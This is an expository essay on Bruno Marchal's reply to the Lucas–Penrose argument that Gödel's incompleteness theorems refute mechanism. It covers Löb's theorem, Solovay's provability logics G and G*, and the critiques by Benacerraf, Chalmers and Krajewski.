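# Bruno Marchal's rejection of the Lucas–Penrose argument against mechanism

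## The argument that Marchal rejects

Mechanism is the thesis that a human being, mind included, is a machine. Philosophers have debated it since before Descartes, and since the 1960s much of the debate has concerned two theorems of mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose hold that these incompleteness theorems refute mechanism, because the theorems set a limit on every machine and the human mind, in their view, is not subject to it. The Belgian logician and computer scientist Bruno Marchal draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Re: Penrose and algorithms*, a message to an internet discussion list, Marchal (2007) called Penrose "deadly mistaken" on Gödel and described the theorems as a piece of luck for mechanism.

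The two sides in this dispute accept the theorems but disagree about what follows from them. The disagreement depends on conditions that popular statements of the theorems often omit.

### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given sequence of sentences is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if it always proves one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states the two theorems roughly as follows.

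- **First theorem.** Any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete: its language contains sentences that it neither proves nor refutes.
- **Second theorem.** No such system, if it is consistent, can prove its own consistency.

For the first theorem, the "certain amount" of arithmetic can be Robinson arithmetic, which consists of seven simple axioms about successor, addition and multiplication. The standard proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more, including some induction (the principle that if zero has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it). Peano arithmetic, which adds induction for every formula of the language, is enough for both theorems. Some weaker theories are not subject to either theorem. The theory of addition without multiplication, for example, is complete.

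Both theorems concern provability in a particular system. When one system cannot prove a sentence, another can, if only by taking the sentence as an axiom. The second theorem also does not rule out a convincing proof of consistency from outside the system. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

Because the dispute is about machines, this section treats such a system as a machine that produces its theorems. Bp stands for "the machine proves p". Marchal also reads it as "the machine believes p", meaning only that the machine asserts p. The machine can express B in its own language because Gödel found a way to give every formula and every proof a code number. This makes "x is a proof of y" a relation between numbers that the machine can check by calculation, and Bp is the arithmetical statement that some number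 codes a proof of p. The statement that the machine is consistent is ¬B⊥, where ⊥ stands for any contradiction (Marchal writes f).

Now for any property that the machine's language can express, there is a sentence which the machine proves equivalent to the claim that this same sentence has the property. Logicians call this the diagonalisation lemma. Applied to the property of being unprovable, it gives the Gödel sentence γ, for which the machine proves

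γ ↔ ¬Bγ.

Expositions often paraphrase γ as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this paraphrase, since the equivalence guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not the same meaning.

Suppose that the machine proves γ. Some number then codes the proof, the machine can verify this by calculation, and so it proves Bγ too. But from γ and the equivalence it also gets ¬Bγ, and it has contradicted itself. A consistent machine therefore does not prove γ. It follows that γ is true, because γ is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of γ, and none does. (That the machine does not prove ¬γ either takes a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the need for it in 1936 by using a different sentence.)

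The second theorem comes from carrying out the same reasoning inside the machine. A machine with enough induction can prove the conditional ¬B⊥ → γ. If it could also prove ¬B⊥, it could prove γ, which a consistent machine cannot do. Marchal derives the same result from Löb's theorem, a more general fact about what such a machine can prove about its own proofs.

Consistency is a weaker property than soundness, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. A machine is sound if everything it proves is true, that is, if Bp → p holds for every p. Marchal also calls this correctness or accuracy. A sound machine is consistent, since no contradiction is true. The converse fails, and the second theorem provides a counterexample. Peano arithmetic, if consistent, does not prove ¬B⊥, so adding B⊥ to its axioms does not produce a contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent but not sound,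 because its new axiom, that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, is false.

### Lucas's argument and Penrose's version

Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, a retrospect, records that he read his paper to the Oxford Philosophical Society on 30 October 1959. It appeared in the journal *Philosophy* two years later. The reasoning of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, comes to this:

1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. It has finitely many parts, hence finitely many types of operation and built-in assumptions, and one could write these down as rules and axioms. What the machine can produce as true is then what the system can prove.
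2. A machine that is to model the mind must be able to do arithmetic, because minds can. So there is a Gödel sentence γ for it.
3. If the machine is consistent, it cannot produce γ as true.
4. We can see that γ is true.
5. So we can do something that this machine cannot do, and we are not this machine.
6. The same goes for every machine. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

In step 1, Lucas allows a machine to include a randomising device, such as one driven by radioactive decay, as long as the device chooses only among operations that the rules permit. The choices then affect which theorems the machine actually proves, but not which ones it could prove.

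Step 6 has to deal with an obvious repair, which is to add γ to the machine's axioms. This produces a different machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even if an operator adds Gödel sentences without end, the new axioms must come from some finite rule, so the enlarged system still has a sentence that it cannot prove. Alan Turing had objected earlier that a person can defeat only one machine at a time in this way, never all machines at once. Lucas accepts this but thinks it beside the point. He claims that for each machine there is some truth that it misses and the mind does not, and that this is enough to show that the mind is not identical with any of them. He does not claim that every machine misses the same truth, or that minds are better than machines in general. He compares the argument to a game in which the mechanist first proposes a definite machine and Lucas then looks for something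 that it cannot do.

Step 4 is the one that needs the machine's consistency. In step 3 consistency appears as a condition, and the step is simply Gödel's theorem. In step 4 the condition has gone. What Gödel's reasoning yields is that *if* the machine is consistent, γ is true, so anyone who asserts γ outright must also be in a position to assert that the machine is consistent. (Lucas is not always careful here. At one point he writes as if a consistent system could prove only truths, which would make consistency the same as soundness, although he later notes that adding the negation of γ gives a system that is consistent and unsound. The slip does no harm at step 4, since consistency is all that the truth of γ requires.)

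Lucas saw that the step needs support. Hilary Putnam had raised the point with him in conversation, and Lucas concedes in his 1961 paper that there is no absolute proof of a machine's consistency: "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are." He then argues that we are. People do contradict themselves, he says, but they treat a contradiction as a mistake and withdraw one half of it, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence. He also thinks that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, and that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency from within the system, not an informal argument from outside it.

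In the retrospect, Lucas puts the burden on the mechanist. He asks whether the proposed machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mechanist says yes, the machine is inconsistent and will prove everything, including 0 = 1, so nobody need take it seriously as a model of a mind. If the mechanist says no, there is at least one sentence the machine does not prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. Lucas infers the machine's consistency from the mechanist's answer, so he does not have to establish it himself.

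Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He worked from a result closely related to Gödel's, Turing's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. Lucas had compared the machine with a single, reasonably numerate person, while Penrose considered the mathematical community as a whole and argued that no algorithm could account for its work. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he answered critics and added a second argument, which relies on mathematicians' knowledge that their own reasoning is sound. Penrose also drew conclusions about nature that Lucas does not share. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* recounts, he concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, in particular in the microtubules of cells, and that explaining it may take a revolution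 in physics.

### Marchal and his definition of mechanism

Marchal came to the question from modal logic, the logic of operators such as "necessarily" and, in his case, "provably". In January 1987 he joined IRIDIA, an institute for artificial intelligence research at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, where he taught modal logic and lectured on its use in the theory of Gödelian self-reference. This work led to a long French text, "Conscience et mécanisme", which he describes in *The Amoeba’s Secret* (Marchal, 2023), the English version of a memoir he completed around 2000. He wrote the 750-page text between 1989 and 1994 and submitted it as a doctoral thesis early in 1995. By his account, the examiners declared it unacceptable without hearing him. His publication list dates the text to 1994, when he finished it, but Marchal (2004) uses the year of submission. In *Conscience et Mecanisme*,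 a message announcing that the text was online, he calls it the 1995 Brussels thesis and remarks that nobody had ever defended it or attacked it.

He took his doctorate at Lille instead, on 2 June 1998, with "Calculabilité, Physique et Cognition". The new thesis condenses the last two of the nine main sections of the Brussels text. Its chief claim is that if mechanism is true, physics must be derivable from the psychology of machines. The reply to Lucas and Penrose is a preliminary to that project, and in English it appears mostly in short passages. One is in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (Marchal 2004), an invited talk. Another opens a paper on Plotinus for a 2007 conference in Siena, and he quoted it in full in the message on Penrose of that year. The rest is scattered through his many posts to the everything-list, an internet forum for discussing, among other things, theories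 on which all possible worlds exist. Marchal (2017) still objected to Penrose's use of Gödel, and in *Gödel's Miracle and Why Conventionalism makes no sense in Computer Science*, Marchal (2020) argued on the list that mathematics is more than a convention of language.

The 2004 talk contains Marchal's fullest definition of the thesis he wants to protect, which he calls digital mechanism, or "comp". The thesis is the conjunction of three assumptions.

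The **"yes doctor" hypothesis** is that there is some level of description, which Marchal calls the substitution level, at which a computer could do the work of my parts without my noticing any change in my experience. It is named after a patient who accepts an artificial brain from a doctor. These parts are usually the brain, but they could also include the body or even a large piece of the surroundings, provided that a computer can simulate all of it exactly.

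Church's thesis is the claim that a universal machine, such as a Turing machine, can compute every function that a definite procedure can compute. It implies that all universal machines compute the same functions and that each can simulate any other exactly, ignoring the time it takes. Marchal also derives incompleteness from this thesis, and that derivation is the basis for his claim that Gödel's results favour mechanism.

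**Arithmetical realism** is the view that statements of arithmetic, such as "1 + 1 = 2", Goldbach's conjecture or the claim that a certain program will stop, are true or false independently of any person and of the physical universe. Marchal's definition does not include the much stronger doctrine that only numbers exist.

Marchal adopts the conjunction as a working hypothesis and does not argue that it is true. Lucas claims to have refuted mechanism, so to answer him Marchal needs to show only that Gödel's theorems do not refute the hypothesis.

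The definition also differs from the mechanism that Lucas attacks. In Lucas's game, the mechanist must name a definite machine and stick to it, whereas the "yes doctor" hypothesis asserts only that a correct substitution level exists. Marchal holds that nobody can know which level is correct, so the doctor has to bet on one. Lucas answers mechanists who refuse to name a machine by arguing that if he is a machine at all, he is a particular machine, and it must be possible in principle to find out which one. Marchal agrees that anyone who is a machine is a particular machine, but denies that it must be possible to find out which.

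## What a Löbian machine can prove about its own limits

Lucas compares what a machine can prove with what a person can see to be true of it. Marchal's basic objection is that a machine with enough arithmetic can apply most of Gödel's reasoning to itself. Theorems establish how far it can take this reasoning.

### The conditions on the machine

In the 2004 talk, Marchal proposes to "interview" a machine, which he specifies by what it asserts. It asserts every tautology of classical propositional logic, and if it asserts p and p → q, it sooner or later asserts q. It also has enough arithmetic, including some induction, to prove every true Σ1 sentence. A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a calculation can settle P(n) for any given n. Examples are the claim that a certain program will stop and Bp, the claim that some number codes a proof of p.

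There are three further conditions, which concern B:

1. If the machine proves p, it proves Bp.
2. For every p, the machine proves Bp → BBp.
3. For all p and q, the machine proves B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq).

Peano arithmetic meets all three, and *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, explains why. Condition 1 holds because Peano arithmetic can check any given proof by calculation. Condition 3 holds because a proof of p → q and a proof of p can be joined, with q added as the last line, and Peano arithmetic can prove that this always works. Condition 2 is much more laborious to prove, because the argument for condition 1 has to be carried out inside Peano arithmetic, which takes about a dozen pages. Marchal derives condition 2 from a more general fact. With induction, the machine proves p → Bp for every Σ1 sentence p, and Bp is itself a Σ1 sentence.

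The machine also needs sentences that refer to themselves, and the diagonalisation lemma supplies them. Marchal proves the lemma as follows. Let subst(x, x) be the code of the sentence formed by putting the number x in place of the variable in the formula with code x. Given a property P that the language can express, let m be the code of the formula P(subst(X, X)), and let k be the sentence P(subst(m, m)). Putting m into the formula with code m gives k, so subst(m, m) is the code of k. The machine can verify this by calculation, so it proves that k is true if and only if the code of k has the property P. The property can be simple. In Marchal's example, the machine proves a sentence equivalent to the claim that that sentence's code is an odd number.

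### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence h is provable in Peano arithmetic if Peano arithmetic proves h ↔ Bh. Such a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, while the Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Both answers seemed coherent. Three years later Martin Löb proved that, for any sentence s, if the machine proves Bs → s, then it proves s, so h is provable.

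Suppose the machine proves Bs → s. We apply the diagonalisation lemma to the property "if this is provable, then s" to get a sentence k. The machine proves the following lines.

1. k ↔ (Bk → s), by the diagonalisation lemma.
2. B(k → (Bk → s)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. Bk → B(Bk → s), from line 2 by condition 3.
4. Bk → (BBk → Bs), from line 3 by condition 3 again.
5. Bk → BBk, by condition 2.
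6. Bk → Bs, from lines 4 and 5.
7. Bs → s, by supposition.
8. Bk → s, from lines 6 and 7.
9. k, from lines 1 and 8.
10. Bk, from line 9 by condition 1.
11. s, from lines 8 and 10.

Henkin's question now has an answer. The machine proves h ↔ Bh, hence Bh → h, hence h.

Marchal illustrates the proof with a story adapted from the logician Raymond Smullyan. A teacher tells a student who is anxious about an exam that he will pass if he believes he will. The student trusts the teacher (so he believes Bs → s) but still does not believe that he will pass. He visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and a priestess there tells him that if he ever believes she is a knight, he will pass. Given the rules of the island, she is a knight if and only if what she said is true, which is line 1. The student reasons to line 9 and concludes that she is a knight. He therefore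 comes to believe that he will pass, and if the teacher was right, he will. A machine does not need the island, because the diagonalisation lemma provides k for any s. Marchal compares the result to a placebo.

### From Löb's theorem to the second incompleteness theorem

When s is ⊥, the sentence Bs → s becomes B⊥ → ⊥, which is logically equivalent to ¬B⊥, the statement that the machine is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a machine that proves ¬B⊥ also proves ⊥. So a consistent machine does not prove ¬B⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

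The machine can prove a version of this about itself. It first needs Löb's theorem as a sentence of its own language:

B(Bp → p) → Bp.

Call this sentence S. By Löb's theorem, the machine can prove S if it can prove BS → S. Assume BS and B(Bp → p). Condition 2 gives BB(Bp → p), and from this and BS, condition 3 gives BBp. From B(Bp → p) and BBp, condition 3 gives Bp. So the machine can prove BS → S, and therefore S.

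With ⊥ for p, Löb's formula becomes B¬B⊥ → B⊥. Turned round, it is

¬B⊥ → ¬B¬B⊥.

In Marchal's paraphrase, a Löbian machine can prove that if it is consistent, then it cannot prove that it is consistent. He imagines asking a machine whether it is consistent. It gives no answer, but eventually "explains" its silence by asserting this conditional.

The converse is also provable, because a machine that proves a contradiction proves everything, including ¬B⊥. So the machine proves that its consistency is equivalent to the unprovability of its consistency, which makes ¬B⊥ a Gödel sentence, and the only one up to provable equivalence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* credits this uniqueness to a theorem that Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, by which such self-referential equations have unique solutions. The machine therefore proves γ ↔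 ¬B⊥, so it can establish that its Gödel sentence γ is true if it is consistent. It lacks only the premise that it is consistent, which Lucas also needs in order to assert γ outright.

When Marchal writes that a machine cannot prove its own consistency, he means that it cannot prove the sentence ¬B⊥, where B is the ordinary provability predicate. Rosser's variant counts p as provable when there is a proof of p and no smaller proof of its negation. If the machine is consistent, the same sentences are provable in both senses. Yet Saitou and Noguchi (2026) note in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* that the machine can prove that ⊥ is not provable in Rosser's sense. The second incompleteness theorem does not apply to Rosser's predicate, because that predicate does not meet all three conditions.

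### Why the machine cannot prove that it is incomplete

Strictly speaking, a rich enough machine cannot prove its own incompleteness if it is consistent.

A machine is incomplete if there is a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove, so to prove itself incomplete it would have to prove that something is unprovable. A Löbian machine proves B⊥ → Bp for every p, meaning that if it is inconsistent, it proves everything. It therefore also proves the contrapositive, ¬Bp → ¬B⊥. If it proved ¬Bp for any p, even 0 = 1, it could prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. So a consistent Löbian machine proves no sentence of the form ¬Bp, although infinitely many of them are true.

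A Löbian machine can prove its own incompleteness only under a hypothesis. Assuming its own consistency, ¬B⊥, it can prove that ¬B⊥ is unprovable. Incompleteness also requires that the negation, B⊥, be unprovable, which consistency does not guarantee. For example, the consistent but unsound system described earlier, Peano arithmetic with B⊥ as an extra axiom, proves its own inconsistency. The machine can prove that both sentences are unprovable if it assumes the stronger hypothesis ¬BB⊥, that it does not prove itself inconsistent. It can also use Rosser's sentence in place of ¬B⊥, and then consistency is enough. In both cases the machine proves a conditional whose antecedent it cannot prove.

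### Why it cannot prove its own soundness

Peano arithmetic is sound, so Bp → p ("if Peano arithmetic proves p, then p is true") holds for every p. Löb's theorem shows that Peano arithmetic proves Bp → p only when it proves p, in which case the conditional is trivial. For instance, it proves B(0 = 0) → 0 = 0 because it proves 0 = 0. It does not prove B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which expresses its own consistency. The restriction also applies to sentences that are not absurd. Peano arithmetic can prove that Goldbach's conjecture is true if provable only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

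A Löbian machine can express its consistency as a single sentence, ¬B⊥, but it cannot even formulate the general statement of its soundness, that everything it proves is true. If its language had a truth predicate, the diagonalisation lemma would give a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, and a contradiction would follow. This is Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetical truth is not definable in arithmetic. The machine can express its soundness only as the infinite list of sentences Bp → p, one for each sentence p.

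### Solovay's two logics

In 1976 the logician Robert Solovay completely described what can be said about provability in the language used so far, which has only letters for sentences, the connectives of propositional logic, ⊥ and B. An interpretation of a formula replaces each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and B with "Peano arithmetic proves".

The axioms of the logic G are the tautologies, B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) and Löb's formula. Its rules are modus ponens and necessitation, which allows one to infer BA from A. Condition 2 need not be an axiom, since it follows from Löb's formula with p ∧ Bp in place of p. Solovay's first theorem is that G proves a formula if and only if Peano arithmetic proves every interpretation of it. The easy half is that Peano arithmetic proves every interpretation of G's theorems. For the other half, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Solovay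 used the fact that any formula G does not prove is false at the root of some finite tree of possible worlds. He constructed arithmetical sentences that imitate the tree. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) gives a stronger version, in which a single interpretation serves for all formulas.

G* starts from all the theorems of G and adds Bp → p for every p. Its only rule is modus ponens. According to Solovay's second theorem, G* proves a formula if and only if every interpretation of it is true. G* therefore covers what is true about the machine's provability, while G covers only what the machine can prove about it.

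G* cannot include the necessitation rule. One of its axioms is B⊥ → ⊥. Necessitation would give B(B⊥ → ⊥), Löb's formula would then give B⊥, and the axiom would give ⊥. The rule fails because it would mean that the machine can prove everything that is true of it.

| Formula | Meaning | Provable by the machine (G) | True of it (G*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬B⊥ → ¬B¬B⊥ | If it is consistent, it cannot prove so | Yes | Yes |
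| B(Bp → p) → Bp | Löb's theorem | Yes | Yes |
| ¬B⊥ | It is consistent | No | Yes |
| ¬B¬B⊥ | It cannot prove its consistency | No | Yes |
| Bp → p | What it proves is true | Not for every p | Yes |
| BBp → Bp | If it proves that it proves p, it does prove p | Not for every p | Yes |
| p → Bp | It proves every truth | Not for every p | Not for every p |

Marchal is most interested in the formulas that are in G* but not in G. He reads them as truths about the machine that it cannot prove or, since he also uses B for belief, cannot believe. He calls G the machine's science and G* its theology, though he allows that one may treat this with some skepticism.

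The gap between G and G* is less mysterious than the word "theology" suggests. Both logics are decidable, so a mechanical procedure can determine whether a formula belongs to the gap. Saitou and Noguchi also include the result that G* proves A exactly when G proves that A follows from the sentences BC → C, one for each formula BC that occurs in A. For example, the machine can derive ¬B¬B⊥ from the two premises B⊥ → ⊥ and B¬B⊥ → ¬B⊥. The machine can prove every truth in the gap conditionally in this way, from a finite number of instances of its own soundness, at least one of which it cannot prove.

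Solovay's theorems also require the machine to be correct. If it proves some false sentence q, then Bq → q is false and G* misdescribes the machine. If it proves its own inconsistency, G is too weak as well, since B⊥ is not a theorem of G. Marchal therefore restricts the interview to machines that are correct about themselves. In a note he concedes that nobody can constructively select the correct machines once machines are at all complex. His results therefore hold for any correct machine but give no method for identifying which machines are correct.

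### What is theorem and what is interpretation

The mathematics here is not in dispute. Saitou and Noguchi have checked both incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem and Solovay's first theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4. Marchal's psychological vocabulary is open to dispute, but the theorems don't depend on it. He calls Löb's formula the fundamental formula of the machine's psychology. He calls a machine that proves this formula "modest", a word he takes from the logician Rohit Parikh, because it proves Bp → p (if it proves p, then p is true) only when it also proves p.

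In September 2004 a correspondent on the everything-list objected to reading B as "believes", because people believe many things they cannot prove. He found "provable" clearer. Marchal answered that he had taken the word from Smullyan, and that B stands for justifiable belief that one can communicate to others. He rejected "is sure of" because the machine cannot prove that what it proves is true, and added that any choice of word has some defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns against reading B as "knows". Logics of knowledge usually take it as an axiom that whatever a person knows is true, but the corresponding principle, Bp → p, is not a theorem of G. Marchal agrees that B is not knowledge, and he defines knowledge separately, as Bp ∧ p.

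The "I" in "if I am consistent" is also a paraphrase. The machine proves a sentence of arithmetic about a machine that certain code numbers describe. The description fits the machine doing the proving, but nothing in the sentence marks it as a description of that machine. Marchal made this point in a December 2005 message, calling this a third-person form of self-reference. In the 2004 talk, he had compared the machine to someone discussing a description of his own body with his surgeon.

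## Marchal's replies to Lucas and Penrose

A Löbian machine can prove that if it is consistent, then its Gödel sentence γ is true. Lucas asserts γ without the condition, and Marchal replies by explaining how Lucas comes to drop it.

### The diagnosis of Lucas

Marchal stated the diagnosis on the everything-list on 19 December 2013, in a message that Weinberg (2013) quotes and answers. He wrote that "Conscience et mécanisme" shows in detail how Löbian machines already refute Lucas, and that Lucas's main error amounts to confusing Bp with Bp ∧ p. He described this error as an implicit assumption of one's own correctness or consistency, and attributed the same assumption to Penrose. He added that he had found 49 errors of logic in Lucas's paper, but the message does not list them.

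Marchal defines knowledge, written Cp, as Bp ∧ p. C⊥ is therefore B⊥ ∧ ⊥, which is false whatever B means, so the machine proves ¬C⊥ by propositional logic alone. The machine knows no contradiction, simply because only truths count as known. But a consistent Löbian machine cannot prove ¬B⊥, the premise it needs to assert γ outright. ¬C⊥ cannot replace that premise, because if the machine proved ¬C⊥ → γ, it would also prove γ. Someone who thinks he could never know a falsehood is right, but if he confuses this with never being able to prove one, he will assume he has the missing premise.

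It is less clear that Lucas makes this slip. *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf 2003, first published in 1967) quotes a sentence that comes close to it, Lucas's claim that we know we are consistent, "apart from our mistakes". If the mistakes include every false assertion, the remaining assertions are all true and therefore consistent, and the same holds for any machine. But Lucas also argues that people withdraw contradictions once they notice them, which is a claim about how people behave and does not depend on confusing Bp with Bp ∧ p. This argument is weak because a readiness to correct contradictions does not show that one's basic principles are free of them. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski 2020) gives the example of Gottlob Frege, whose system of logic turned out to be inconsistent. Marchal's charge that Lucas assumes his own consistency therefore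 fits the text better than the charge of confusion.

### Knowledge as Bp ∧ p

For a correct machine, knowledge and provability cover the same sentences. G* proves Bp ↔ Cp because it contains Bp → p. G proves only Cp → Bp. If G also proved the converse, the machine could prove its own soundness for every p. Marchal observes in the 2004 talk that the two notions therefore coincide, but the machine cannot prove that they do.

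B and C also obey different laws. Cp → p is a tautology, while Bp → p is not a theorem of G. The logic of C is S4Grz, which several logicians found independently. Both G and G* yield this logic, so they agree on formulas that concern only C.

Another difference is that the machine cannot define its knowledge. It can write Bp ∧ p for any particular sentence p, but there is no single predicate K for which it proves Kp ↔ (Bp ∧ p) for every p. Suppose there were. The diagonalisation lemma gives a sentence k for which the machine proves k ↔ ¬Kk. From Kk it can derive k, and from k it can derive ¬Kk, so it proves ¬Kk and therefore k. Having proved k, it also proves Bk, hence Bk ∧ k, hence Kk, which contradicts ¬Kk. In Marchal's version of this argument, an inhabitant of the island of knights and knaves tells a visitor, "You will never know that I am a knight."

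Marchal concludes from this that the knower cannot really believe that it is any machine one could describe from outside, and this might explain why some people would refuse an artificial brain. It might also explain why Lucas's conclusion is attractive, since a machine would find it attractive too. The theorem establishes only that K does not exist, and the rest of his reasoning depends on accepting Bp ∧ p as an account of the first person.

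### Whether the knower sees the Gödel sentence

In April 2017 David Nyman posted a less technical version of Marchal's reply to the everything-list. He suggested that Lucas and Penrose consider computation only from outside and overlook the first-person logic of Bp ∧ p. Nyman (2017) holds that a computational subject has direct perceptual apprehension as well as formal proof, and that this apprehension is the "seeing" of a truth that the formal system cannot prove. Marchal answered "Exact" and added that the Löbian machine already says this.

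Under Marchal's own definition of knowledge, where Cp means Bp ∧ p, a sound machine does not know γ. The sentence γ is true, but the machine does not prove it, so Bγ ∧ γ is false. The same holds for every truth that the machine cannot prove, because Cp implies Bp. The machine does know the conditional ¬B⊥ → γ, which is true and which it proves. Nyman's version also grants Lucas that we see the truth of γ, although Marchal's diagnosis was that Lucas had no right to claim this.

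Brent Meeker (2017) objected the same day that accepting one's Gödel sentence is an inference in language, not a perception. The fallacy in Lucas and Penrose is to assume that you can know which machine you are, and so can see that your Gödel sentence is true. Nyman (2017) replied by appealing to Tarski's criterion of truth as correspondence with the facts. He argued that in the first person the facts are perceptual, so one can directly grasp that an assertion fits them, and then use language to justify the judgement.

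That may fairly describe how someone judges that it is raining, but the Gödel sentence γ is equivalent to the claim that no number codes a proof of it. One can check any given number, but nobody perceives all of them, and those who accept γ infer it from the machine's consistency. Meeker's objection stands, and it is close to what Marchal (2017) wrote in the same discussion. He held that incompleteness shows that if we are machines, we "cannot know for sure which machine we are", but does not show that we are not machines.

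### If we are machines, we cannot know which

Gödel had described this possibility in a lecture of 1951, which remained unpublished until 1995. Benacerraf worked it out in detail in 1967. He lets S* be everything that follows logically from what I can prove. He grants Lucas that I prove only truths, and that I can therefore prove S* to be consistent. Now suppose that there is a machine W such that

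- I can prove that W has basic arithmetic;
- I can prove that everything W proves is in S*;
- W proves everything in S*.

I can then prove that W is consistent, since its theorems all belong to a consistent set. W proves everything in S*, so it also proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. S* contains all of W's theorems, so S* is inconsistent too. But we granted that S* is consistent, so no machine meets all three conditions.

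Lucas would infer that no machine proves everything in S*. Benacerraf points out that one can instead give up either claim about what I can prove. I may be a machine whose program is too complex for me to discover. He adds that W has to be given by its program, because nobody could construct the Gödel sentence of a black box by watching its output. If W proves everything in S*, I cannot establish the other two conditions for any copy of W, even one that I do not recognise as resembling me.

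Marchal's wording is slightly stronger than this supports. Benacerraf's derivation assumes that I can prove my own consistency. Krajewski notes that without that assumption, I might find the program of the machine I am, but I would then be unable to prove its Gödel sentence. Gödel's theorem only rules out my being equivalent to a consistent machine while also being able to prove the sentence that expresses its consistency. Marchal also argues from the substitution level that we cannot know which machine we are.

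### Penrose's answer to the unknowable machine

In the 2004 talk, Marchal said that Penrose acknowledged this "nuance" in his second book but curiously did not take it into account. He repeated the complaint in the 2013 message, and in 2017 he wrote that Penrose "dismisses that correction".

"Dismisses" is more accurate than "does not take into account". In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose had already considered the idea of an algorithm too obscure for us to validate, and replied that it "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about". In chapter 2 of *Shadows of the Mind*, he concludes only that no "knowably sound" system captures our mathematical reasoning. In *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, a review of that book, Chalmers (1995) accepts this conclusion and says the argument rests mainly on chapter 3, where Penrose tries to show that a system we could not know to be sound is untenable.

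Krajewski sets out three cases that Penrose distinguishes. We might know the formal system and know that it is equivalent to the mind, know the system but not that it is equivalent, or be unable to know the system at all. Penrose thinks the second case very implausible, because we would see that the system's axioms are true and its rules valid, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. He concedes that he cannot exclude this case "on rigorous logical grounds alone". Against the third case, he argues that artificial intelligence works with programs that people can know, and that the case would in any event reduce to one of the others.

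Chalmers objects that the system need not look like a set of axioms and rules. It could be a simulation of a whole brain that takes a statement as input and eventually outputs yes or no. A theorem of William Craig guarantees that an equivalent set of axioms and rules exists, but the rules could be as complicated as the simulation, and we would have no way of seeing that they are valid. Putnam made the related point that someone could have a program's complete text and still be unable to tell what it does. Krajewski illustrates this with Luke, a robot that evolves over many generations on the Moon and whose mathematical abilities exactly match Lucas's. No one, including Luke, could analyse his program well enough to establish that it is consistent.

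Penrose did answer the point that Marchal says he neglected, but only by assuming that any system underlying our mathematics would resemble the mathematics we know, and a mechanist has no reason to grant that.

### Penrose's second argument

Later in chapter 3 Penrose gives an argument that does not require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound. Chalmers thought it much the more interesting of the two and noted that most commentators had missed it. In outline:

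1. Suppose that the system F captures my reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that I am sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the further axiom "I am F". The axiom is true on the supposition, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just reasoned that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F captures my reasoning, so F proves this conditional.
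6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 4.
7. So I am not F, and the same argument works for every system.

Step 2 introduces the belief in one's own soundness, and Chalmers argues that this belief produces a contradiction even without F. He considers a system whose beliefs meet the same three conditions as B in the interview with the Löbian machine. The system need not be a computer. If it has Peano arithmetic and also asserts its own consistency, it can derive a contradiction by the proof of the second incompleteness theorem. Penrose blamed the supposition that he is F, but Chalmers blames the belief in one's own soundness: "Perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know unassailably that we are sound." Marchal finds the same fault in both Lucas and Penrose. Chalmers credits the central argument to Daryl McCullough.

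Penrose replied that the contradiction would not arise if the argument kept to sentences of the form "every number n has the property P", where we can check each case by calculation. Krajewski answered that a contradiction still follows from two assumptions, that some system captures the mind and that we know this system to be sound. One can avoid the contradiction by dropping only the second assumption.

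A more formal analysis also shows the confusion between Bp and Bp ∧ p. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern writes K for what the human mind can prove by any means and reconstructs the argument line by line. The argument needs two principles: that Kp implies p, and that whatever one has proved, one can also prove to be in K. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that no consistent theory with basic arithmetic can have both principles for a predicate K. The same reasoning proves that the machine cannot define its knowledge.

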